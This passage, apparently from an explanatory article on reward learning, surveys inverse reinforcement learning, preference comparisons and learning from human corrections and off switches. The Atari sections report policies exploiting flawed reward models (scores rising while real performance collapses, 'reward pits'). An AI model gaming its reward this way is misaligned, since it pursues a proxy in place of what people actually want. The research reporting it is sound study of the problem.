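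Ho and Ermon prove that if the learner runs maximum causal entropy inference with no restriction on the reward, then finds the best policy for the inferred reward, that policy has exactly the person's occupancy measure. The reward is only a set of multipliers that enforce this match, like the feature weights in the maximum entropy method. The learner could therefore match the occupancy measures directly, without inferring a reward.

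Exact matching is a bad idea when demonstrations are limited, because the learner would avoid every step that didn't appear in them. Ho and Ermon instead minimise a smooth measure of the difference. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives their objective as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero when they are identical, minus an entropy bonus.

To estimate this divergence from samples, the learner trains a second network, the discriminator $D(s,a)$, to output the probability that a step came from the person and not from the learner's policy. Up to constants, the full objective is

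$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the person's policy and $H$ is causal entropy. The learner runs its policy, trains $D$ to separate the two sets of steps, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to make the policy take more of the steps that $D$ attributes to the person, and repeats. Generative adversarial networks produce realistic images in a similar way.

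*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) explains that, for a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator's output $D$ for a step is the person's occupancy of that step divided by the sum of the person's and the learner's. Suppose the person takes route B nine times in ten and route A otherwise, while the learner takes each equally often. $D$ is then $0.1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.17$ for the first step towards A and $0.9/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.64$ for the first step towards B, which pushes the learner towards B. Once the learner also takes B nine times in ten, both values are 0.5 and no longer push it towards either route.

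A converged discriminator is useless as a reward because it gives everything the same score. During training, the discriminator shows only where the learner's behaviour still differs from the person's, as the changing weights did in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class the method as inverse reinforcement learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also notes that the discriminator's scores might not correspond to a true reward.

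Like behavioural cloning, the method recovers a policy. Its advantage over cloning is that the learner practises in the environment. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake can end up in a state the person never visited, where it is likely to make a larger one. Ho and Ermon say that, for this reason, cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data. A learner that matches occupancy measures gets a low score for drifting into unfamiliar states and can learn to avoid them.

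### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the adversarial training but gave the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The learner can calculate $\pi(a \mid s)$ from its own policy, so it only has to train $f$. When the learner's policy matches the expert's and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, $\exp(f)$ equals $\pi_E(a \mid s)$, so $f$ converges to $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ rather than a constant.

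This is the reward that can explain any behaviour at all. It scores each action by how often the person took it, so it stops being useful when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

They train both parts together as one discriminator and afterwards keep only $g$.

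The two rooms joined by a door give a numerical example, in which being in room 2 has a reward of 1, being in room 1 has a reward of 0, and using the door has no penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational person in either room chooses room 2 as the next room 71% of the time. Without the split, the learned reward is $\log 0.71 = -0.34$ for every move that leads to room 2 and $\log 0.29 = -1.24$ for every move that leads to room 1. If somebody bolts the door, a machine in room 1 with this reward keeps pushing the door, because pushing still scores −0.34 and staying put scores −1.24.

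With the split, the learner can reproduce those four numbers only if $g$ and $h$ are both higher by 1 in room 2. It has therefore recovered the true difference between the rooms. Pushing a bolted door is now worth no more than standing still, and if there is another way into room 2, the machine will look for it.

Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward leads to the right behaviour under any transition probabilities if

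- the person's true reward depends only on the state;
- the learned reward also depends only on the state;
- the transitions link all the states, in the same sense as in the chessboard example;
- the learned reward reproduces the best policy exactly in the original environment.

If the transitions are also deterministic, a fully trained $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. These conditions are hard to meet. Someone who dislikes using the door itself violates the first, and no finite set of demonstrations guarantees that $g$ is fully trained.

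### The ant that lost two legs

To test this, Fu and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that runs forwards. The demonstrations came from a policy that they had trained on the true reward, which they then hid from the learner. After the learner had inferred a reward, they disabled and shrank the ant's two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The table shows how well the ant then did according to the true reward, averaged over five runs:

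| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Policy from generative adversarial imitation, reused unchanged | −58.8 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning, reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning, reward on states only | −43.4 |
| Split discriminator, reward on states only | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

The ant trained on the split discriminator's reward learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, a gait it had never seen. The other methods failed to make it move forwards at all. In a second test, only the state-only version of the split discriminator could consistently guide a point to its goal after the walls of a maze had moved.

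A score of 130 is well below the 316 reached with the true reward, and the rival methods weren't very strong. Generative adversarial imitation has no reward to retrain with, so its old policy had to control a body it was never trained for. Adversarial guided cost learning, which evaluates whole trajectories at once, had scored only 461 on the healthy ant, compared with 1,359 for generative adversarial imitation. Its failure on the disabled ant is therefore weak evidence about whether its reward transfers.

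The result may also be hard to reproduce. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the experiment with code from Fu and colleagues but couldn't match the performance they reported for the split discriminator. Its own method, which matches how often the ant visits each state, did teach the disabled ant to crawl.

Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with no change to its body, the split discriminator scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward that could also depend on actions.

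### Learning action values directly

Adversarial methods train two networks against each other, which can be unstable. A newer family of methods avoids this by searching for $Q$ instead of the reward. Like the faster Bayesian sampler, these methods exploit the fact that getting a reward from $Q$ takes only a subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $V$ is again the soft maximum of $Q$ over the actions.

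IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, substitutes this reward into the maximum causal entropy objective. The learner then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big] - \psi(r),$$

where $\psi$ is a penalty on extreme rewards. The first term is the person's return under the implied reward. The second is the best soft value available under the same reward, which the learner can calculate from $Q$ without any planning. It trains a single network, and it can use recorded transitions in place of the transition probabilities.

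The penalty turns out to be essential. Along any trajectory, the discounted sum of $V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is $V(s_0)$, so without the penalty the objective simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is behavioural cloning with early steps weighted more heavily. It determines how the actions in each state compare but not the value of the state itself, which is the same number per state that was missing before. IQ-Learn therefore recovers a policy and one of the rewards that fit it, and the penalty rather than the evidence determines which one.

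GLADIUS, which Kang and colleagues published in 2025, replaces this arbitrary choice with the economists' anchor action. It fits $Q$ to the observed actions while requiring the subtraction to give the reward that the researcher claims to know for the anchor. This determines the missing numbers, so the learner can calculate the reward of every other action from recorded transitions. GLADIUS recovers the actual reward if the claim about the anchor is right, but otherwise the error spreads to the other actions, as it did when staying in room 2 was secretly unpleasant.

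### Keeping track of uncertainty

All of these methods return a single reward, whereas Bayesian methods return a distribution over rewards but have mostly been limited to small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the Bayesian approach with the shortcut from $Q$ to reward. It also replaces sampling with variational inference, in which the learner assumes that the posterior has a simple shape and adjusts the shape's parameters until it fits well.

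Their network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the $Q$ of each action in each state, along with a list of numbers that determines how strongly any two of these values are correlated. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)} \log p(a \mid s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{distribution over rewards} \,\|\, \text{prior}\big).$$

The first term favours $Q$ values that explain the person's actions, using the Boltzmann formula averaged over the uncertainty in $Q$. The second penalises the implied distribution over rewards for differing from the prior. Both terms need approximations because neither the Boltzmann average nor the largest of several uncertain $Q$ values has a convenient formula.

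The learner's uncertainty about the reward depends heavily on the correlations between its value estimates. Suppose its errors in the value of an action now and the value of the state it leads to each have a standard deviation of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation for the reward is $\sqrt{100 + 81} \approx 13.5$. If they always move together, it is $10 - 9 = 1$. Errors along the same path usually move together, so a learner that ignored this would greatly overstate its uncertainty about the reward.

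In 2021, Chan and van der Schaar proposed an earlier variational method that kept a single estimate of $Q$. Bajgar and colleagues say this made it far too confident about the reward. They tested their own method on grid worlds, a lunar landing game, simulated motorway driving and two Atari games, and say it is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels. The learner can use its uncertainty to choose the starting state from which another demonstration would be most informative.

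However, the network learns to estimate uncertainty only in states that appear in its training data. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding states that the person didn't visit to that data, since a measure of uncertainty is most useful there. Like the economists' confidence intervals, the method assumes that its model of how people choose is correct.

### Routes for Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues avoided most of these newer methods in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Their road network had 200 million states, and its transitions were known, but planning took a lot of computation. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world application.

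Barnes and colleagues learned a reward instead of a policy because the best turn at a junction depends on the destination. A policy or a $Q$ function would have to cover every combination of junction and destination, while a reward needs only one number for each move in the network. Google can calculate these numbers once, store them, and use a fast route-finding algorithm whenever somebody asks for directions.

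They made training affordable in several ways:

- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel.
- They merged road segments that had only one possible continuation and split up the most complicated junctions. In tests, this made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy.
- They started the backward pass from the value of the best route to the destination, which an ordinary route planner finds quickly. This made maximum entropy training 16% faster.
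- They modelled the driver as a noisy chooser for the next $H$ steps only, and assumed the best route from there on.

The last of these connects three of the classical methods. With $H = 0$, it is maximum margin planning without a separate margin term. With $H = 1$, it is Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action model, and with unlimited $H$ it is maximum entropy. The best setting was $H = 10$, which trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may think this way, considering many routes nearby and approximating the rest, but the differences in accuracy seem too small to establish that.

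The final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. Nearly all of its 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road.

The reported gain of 16 to 24% in route quality is an increase in the share of suggested routes that exactly matched the driver's actual route. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which there was no worldwide data, and comes from tests in nine metropolitan areas.

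The choice of algorithm made little difference. In the nine test areas, the new method got 50.3% of car routes right, and maximum entropy got 50.1% with the same kind of reward model. The flexibility of the reward mattered more, since the new method got only 45.5% with a simple linear reward. Some of what the flexible model learned was corrections to the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment. Such corrections improve the directions but don't show what drivers like.

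An adjustment for one road also can't transfer to a newly built one, so the new road's reward would have to come from the model's more general features. The learned reward does work for new destinations on the same map.

Exact matching is also an imperfect measure of what people want. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so many were presumably following a route Google had suggested. A model can score well by predicting those suggestions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after careful filtering, their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect drivers' true preferences.

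## How is a reward learned from comparisons?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for tasks where a person can recognise the behaviour they want but can't produce it. For example, few people could steer a one-legged simulated robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts is better. The learner shows the person two trajectories and the person picks the better one, so the choice set contains only those two.

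With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the numerator gives

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)]\big)} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)]\big).$$

Here $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ means the person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

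A reward model is a neural network, $r_\theta$, that outputs the inferred reward. To train it, the learner makes the person's answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the logistic loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(\tau^+) - r_\theta(\tau^-)\big),$$

where $\tau^+$ is the trajectory that the person preferred in each pair and $\tau^-$ is the other one. The scale of $r_\theta$ absorbs $\beta$. Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. An answer with $P = 0.02$ therefore pushes 49 times as hard as one with $P = 0.98$. If the person calls the two equally good, the pair counts half in each direction.

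Learning a reward from comparisons is ordinary classification. The learner doesn't have to sum over all possible trajectories, know the transition probabilities or solve a planning problem until it uses the reward to choose actions.

### Choosing the question

Suppose again that the learner in the office thinks $w = 0$ and $w = 3$ are equally likely, and that $\beta$ is 1. It asks whether the person prefers route A or route B, and the person says B. The probability of that answer is $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$ if $w$ is 0 and $\sigma(4) = 0.982$ if $w$ is 3, so the belief in $w = 3$ rises from 0.50 to 0.89, as much as it did when the learner watched the person walk route B. If the learner asks about B and C instead and the person prefers B, the belief stays at 0.50, because the reward for B is 4 higher than the reward for C whether or not the person minds the rug.

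So it matters a lot which question the learner asks. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person never makes mistakes, Jeon and colleagues point out, each answer cuts the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and rules out one side. Preferring B to A rules out every $w$ below 1. A popular method called volume removal looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most. With a noisy person no reward function disappears completely, so the learner adds up how much probability each one loses. If $\bar p(c)$ is the learner's own forecast of answer $c$, averaged over its beliefs about the reward, the expected loss is

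$$1 - \sum_c \bar p(c)^2.$$

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that the best possible question by this measure is to show the person two identical trajectories. The forecast of the person's answer is then exactly 50:50, which maximises the measure, but the answer reveals nothing. Volume removal works in practice only because the search for a question usually gets stuck before it finds this one. Even then, it tends to find pairs that are almost identical. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, will ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

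Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the highest expected information gain, which they write as a difference between two entropies:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big].$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, given their actual reward. The learner gains most when it can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy. For the office, the two measures are:

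| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.495 | 0.66 |
| A or C | 0.376 | 0.30 |
| B or C | 0.035 | 0 |
| B or an identical copy of B | 0.500 | 0 |

A or C is a mediocre question because someone with $w = 3$ finds the two routes equally bad and would answer at random.

In simulations, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, and people who used both methods with a real robot found the information-gain questions easier. With information gain, the learner can also stop asking when no remaining question would gain enough information to justify the person's effort. Suppose that the effort of answering a question is justified only by a gain of at least 0.1 bits. After one answer in favour of B, asking about A and B again would gain 0.33 bits, so the learner should ask. After a second answer in favour of B, asking a third time would gain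 only 0.06 bits, so it should stop. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but a real person asked the same question twice would probably repeat their first answer.

A large neural network has no exact posterior from which to calculate these quantities. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This method sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random.

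### The experiments of 2017 to 2019

In Christiano and colleagues' system, a policy practised the task to maximise the reward predicted by the current reward model, while people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and the reward model trained on their answers. The model assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, the formula would give a careless answer to an easy question almost zero probability, and training would distort the reward to fit that answer. In the office example, the same assumption would reduce the belief in $w = 3$ after one preference for B from 0.89 to 0.86.

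They tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games whose true reward they hid from the learner. With 700 human answers, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight robot tasks. With 5,500 answers on each of seven Atari games, the results were uneven. The method beat the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in the racing game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. People took three to five seconds on an average comparison, so the experiments took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

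People need to keep comparing behaviour while the policy learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In three of nine games, the reward model's score rose while the real score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly. When people kept making comparisons during training, they could mark such behaviour down as soon as it appeared.

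Ibarz and colleagues mainly wanted to combine comparisons with demonstrations. A person answering comparisons supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour, and can't express a preference for something the policy never does. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring at all, comparisons alone led to no progress. The researchers therefore first trained the policy to imitate a human player, then improved it with up to 6,800 comparisons. Most answers came from a program that knew the game's score. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

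*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses comparisons to help a learner improve on bad demonstrations. Most methods for demonstrations look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so the learner ends up about as good as the demonstrator. Suppose someone clumsy walks to the desk twice, in 10 steps and then in 8, avoiding the rug both times, and says that the second walk was better. If the learner treats both walks as good choices, it might conclude that this person enjoys walking. The ranking lets it conclude instead that extra steps are bad, and then look for routes shorter than 8 steps, which nobody has shown it.

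For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by score. They cut the recordings into thousands of pairs of short clips, assumed that the clip from the better game was the better clip, and trained a reward model with the logistic loss. This labelling is often wrong, since a bad game can contain good moments, but the errors largely average out. A new policy then trained on the reward model for 50 million frames. The table gives real scores for five of the games, including those of generative adversarial imitation:

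| Game | Best demonstration | Reward from rankings | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |

The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although these figures are for the best of three runs. The enormous score in Q\*bert was also partly luck, because the learned reward predicted real scores poorly and the policy happened to find a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. In Hero, a similarly poor reward led to a score of zero. When online workers ranked the recordings instead, they agreed with the true order for only 63% to 88% of pairs, but the policy still beat the demonstrator in five games.

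### Comparisons on real robots

These experiments relied on simulators in which a policy can practise for millions of steps. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that such practice is too slow on a real robot, and that a single overall comparison is often ambiguous. If one attempt at setting a table is faster and the other is more careful, people may not know which to prefer. Their annotators use their own words to name the qualities that matter, such as speed or formality, and compare the two attempts on each. One reward model learns from all these comparisons, taking the name of the quality as an input. The policy then learns to reproduce recorded behaviour given that behaviour's score on every quality, and at run time someone sets those scores high.

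This method did better than methods based on overall comparisons or on success and failure alone, by 38 percentage points on four real tasks and two simulated ones. It could also combine qualities that never appeared together in a recording. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right peg quickly, but the recordings showed it using either the left peg quickly or the right peg slowly.

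Separate comparisons don't show how a person trades one goal against another. In the office, a person asked about steps would prefer route A, and a person asked about the rug might prefer B, but neither answer reveals $w$, the number of steps they would walk to avoid a rug cell. Torne and colleagues leave $w$ to whoever sets the target scores, which works only if that person knows what they want and the robot can deliver it.

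Other recent work aims to reduce the human effort needed for comparisons. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's physical interventions during training as preferences, and tests this on three tasks with a real robot arm. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) returns to the problem of choosing questions for neural networks. It also uses recordings of real robots, pairing a successful attempt with a failed one so that nobody has to answer questions. Such pairs can't show which of two successful attempts is better, and many of the recorded tasks had too few successes to provide these pairs.

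### What do people compare?

All the reward models from 2017 to 2019 assume that people compare the sums of the rewards in two clips. The sum over a clip is its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this. Imagine a task with a penalty of 1 per step, one clip of two steps towards the goal and another of two steps away from it. Both sums are −2, but most people would prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available:

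$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best policy. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away together have a regret of 4, since the person wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Negative regret replaces the summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The choice between these models can reverse what the learner infers. Suppose the rug covers the first two cells of route A, and the learner shows a clip of the first two steps of A and a clip of the first two steps of B. The rewards in the clips sum to $-2 - 2w$ for A and $-2$ for B, so under the summed-reward model the log-odds of preferring the rug clip are $-2w$. The regret model also counts the rest of each route. Route A takes 2 fewer steps and crosses 2 rug cells, so the log-odds are $2 - 2w$.

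Someone who doesn't mind the rug and judges by regret prefers the rug clip 88% of the time, because it is on the shorter route. A learner that assumes summed rewards can explain this only with $w = -1$, so it infers that the person likes walking on the rug. If somebody later moves the rug to cover all of route C, this learner will walk 10 steps to the desk instead of 4. Conversely, someone with $w = 0$ who compares sums would choose each clip half the time, and a learner that assumes regret would infer that $w = 1$.

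With a more flexible reward, the learner would make a different error. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies a learner that assumes people compare sums of reward when they actually compare regret. The learner fits $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, the same kind of reward that kept a machine pushing at a bolted door.

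When people compare sums over clips of equal length, adding 2 to the reward of every step also leaves their answers unchanged, because both sums rise by the same amount. But each step in the office would then have a reward of 1 instead of −1, and someone with $w = 0$ should take the longest route. Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons of pieces determine the reward of every possible step therefore needs some pieces of different lengths. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making every episode equally long. The addition does change regret, because a different route becomes the best one. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers always determine which policies are best, even if the person never makes a mistake.

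### The evidence from people

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues had to know their subjects' reward, so they assigned one. Online workers learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Each move cost money, collecting coins earned a little, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

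On answers held out from fitting, the average logistic loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. If every answer had been a clear preference, the regret model would typically have given the person's actual answer a probability of about 0.57, and the summed-reward model about 0.54, so neither predicts individual answers well. The difference between the models mattered more for learning a reward. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often, and with 180 or more, both models always did. However, Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without it.

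The earlier Atari studies contain some unplanned evidence for the same view. Ibarz and colleagues told their annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, in effect asking for summed reward, but the annotators still favoured clips in which the player seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This preference helped in Christiano and colleagues' Enduro experiment, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Ibarz and colleagues' study, it created "reward pits", where the policy went round in circles, collecting reward for seeming about to make progress.

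The regret model requires people to know the best possible action everywhere, and in a hard task they don't. *SP3O* (2026) therefore proposes an intermediate model that accounts for what happens after the clip ends but requires less knowledge of how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the value that the person expects from the clip's last state to the summed reward, and allows that expectation to be wrong. If someone avoids route A because they wrongly think it is blocked, the learner can use this model to attribute the choice to the false belief instead of to the rug. But the learner must then infer two unknown functions from the same answers. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) raises the related difficulty that the value of an action depends on which policy acts next, so a clip from a half-trained policy may look worse if people expect that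 policy to continue.

The models' predictions also differ when outcomes depend on luck. In the side-door example, trying the door is worse than route B on average, but someone who finds it unlocked gets −2, compared with −6 for route B. People should prefer that lucky walk to route B about 98% of the time if they judge the outcome, but prefer route B 88% of the time if they judge the decision. The delivery game had no randomness, so it couldn't show which way people judge.

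Showing people whole trajectories can avoid the dispute, because the models agree when both trajectories start in the same place and end with the task, and nothing is random. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this approach, although it makes it harder for the learner to work out which part of a long trajectory made it better. The models also agree when each option is a single decision, as in most tuning of language models, although *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by where it seems to be going.

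*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make people's answers fit a preference model, rather than changing the model to fit the answers. When the researchers displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, people's answers moved close to whichever model the researchers had chosen. This shows only that such influence is possible, because nobody could display those numbers for an unknown reward. Training people to use one of the models also worked, but on a new task the effect disappeared for one of the models, possibly because the subjects were tired. Rewording the question alone had a significant effect only in some settings. People apparently don't have one fixed way of comparing clips, so a learner's model of their answers should depend on how the question was asked.

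## What do corrections, praise, instructions and proxy rewards reveal?

People rarely sit down to demonstrate a task or answer a machine's questions. More often they push a robot's arm aside, tell it to keep away from something or reach for the off switch. To use such signals in the Boltzmann formula, the learner needs a choice set and a grounding for each. Most of those in the table come from Jeon and colleagues:

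| Signal | Options the person had | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Push on a robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Takeover | Take control or leave the robot alone | The person's own steering, or the robot's plan |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Stopping where it is, or the robot's plan |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
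| Instruction | Every instruction they might have given | A random pick among the trajectories that fit the words |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the designer's tests |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that would have led to it |

### Pushing a robot's arm

Engineers have usually treated a person's push on a robot as a disturbance. The robot gives way for safety and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that a push is evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

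A push happens at one moment, but the learner needs a whole trajectory to score. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore bend the robot's planned trajectory $\tau_R$ smoothly in the direction of the push and treat the result, $\tau_H$, as what the person wanted. Its probability is approximately

$$P(\tau_H \mid \tau_R, \theta) \approx \exp\big(\theta \cdot [f(\tau_H) - f(\tau_R)] - \lambda \lVert \tau_H - \tau_R \rVert^2\big).$$

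The last term reflects people's reluctance to push hard. With a normal prior of variance $\alpha$ on the weights, the most probable weights after the push are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,[f(\tau_H) - f(\tau_R)].$$

The effort term has disappeared because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. The remaining terms are simple enough for the robot to calculate while still moving.

Suppose a robot in the office believes that $w$ is 0 and sets off along route A, but someone pushes it towards route B. If the step penalty stays fixed at 1 and $\alpha$ is 1, the push raises $w$ to 2 because route B avoids two rug cells. Route A now has a reward of −8 and route B has −6, so the robot continues round the rug without another push.

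Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with 10 people and a robot arm that carried a cup. The robot tilted the cup, lifted it too high or moved it over a laptop, and the people had to correct it. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections than when it just gave way. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. The learning task was also fairly easy, because the researchers had told people which behavior to aim for and given the robot the one feature that needed correcting.

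With more features, a push can teach the robot something the person didn't intend. If one cell of route B is beside a window, the update also adds a reward for being near windows, although the person was only thinking about the rug. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) proposes updating only the feature that the push changed most. With this rule, a simulated person with clumsy aim had to correct a robot at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every feature. But the rule can choose the wrong feature. If three cells of route B were beside the window, the learner would infer that the person likes windows and learn nothing about the rug.

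The paper also reports mixed results from a study with 12 people. Updating one feature at a time led to more accurate rewards when two features needed correcting. When only the cup's height was wrong, people were less likely to spoil its angle by accident, but they corrected the height less accurately.

### Taking over and switching off

Someone supervising a self-driving car may do nothing for long stretches, then grab the wheel. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses both the quiet stretches and the takeover as evidence. While the supervisor leaves the car alone, the learner assumes that the driving is good enough, meaning that its action value $Q(s,a)$ is above some threshold $b$. A takeover implies that the value had fallen below $b$. The supervisor's steering then shows a nearly optimal way back to safety.

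These are hard limits instead of Boltzmann probabilities, but they constrain the reward in a similar way. Suppose the threshold $b$ is −8 and the office robot takes route A. If the person doesn't intervene, $-4 - 2w$ is at least −8, so $w$ is at most 2. If they take over, $w$ is greater than 2. A more tolerant person with a threshold of −12 would intervene only if $w$ were above 4, so the learner has to know the supervisor's threshold.

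In tests on a real and a simulated car, the learner learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control. This excludes the time the expert spent watching, which can also be tiring. The learner needed so little control partly because it aimed only to be good enough to avoid interventions, not to find the best action everywhere.

If a supervisor looks away, the learner will mistake inattention for approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model how interventions come about and learn from the moments with and without them. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people also expect a robot not to repeat a mistake after they have shown it what to do in that situation. To meet this expectation, later work by Spencer and colleagues updates the policy in the whole region around each intervention.

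An off switch gives the person two options: stop the robot or let it carry on. Suppose the office robot is about to deliver a parcel along route A, and having the parcel at the desk is worth 8. Carrying on is worth $8 - 4 = 4$ to someone who doesn't mind the rug and $8 - 10 = -2$ to someone who does, while stopping at the door is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the first person presses the switch 1.8% of the time and the second 88% of the time. Pressing it raises the robot's belief that $w = 3$ from 0.50 to 0.98, and leaving it alone lowers that belief to 0.11.

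The learner could draw such a strong conclusion only because it knew what the parcel was worth. Someone who didn't want the parcel would also press the switch, whatever they thought of the rug. (This calculation takes for granted that the robot lets people switch it off.)

### What does praise mean?

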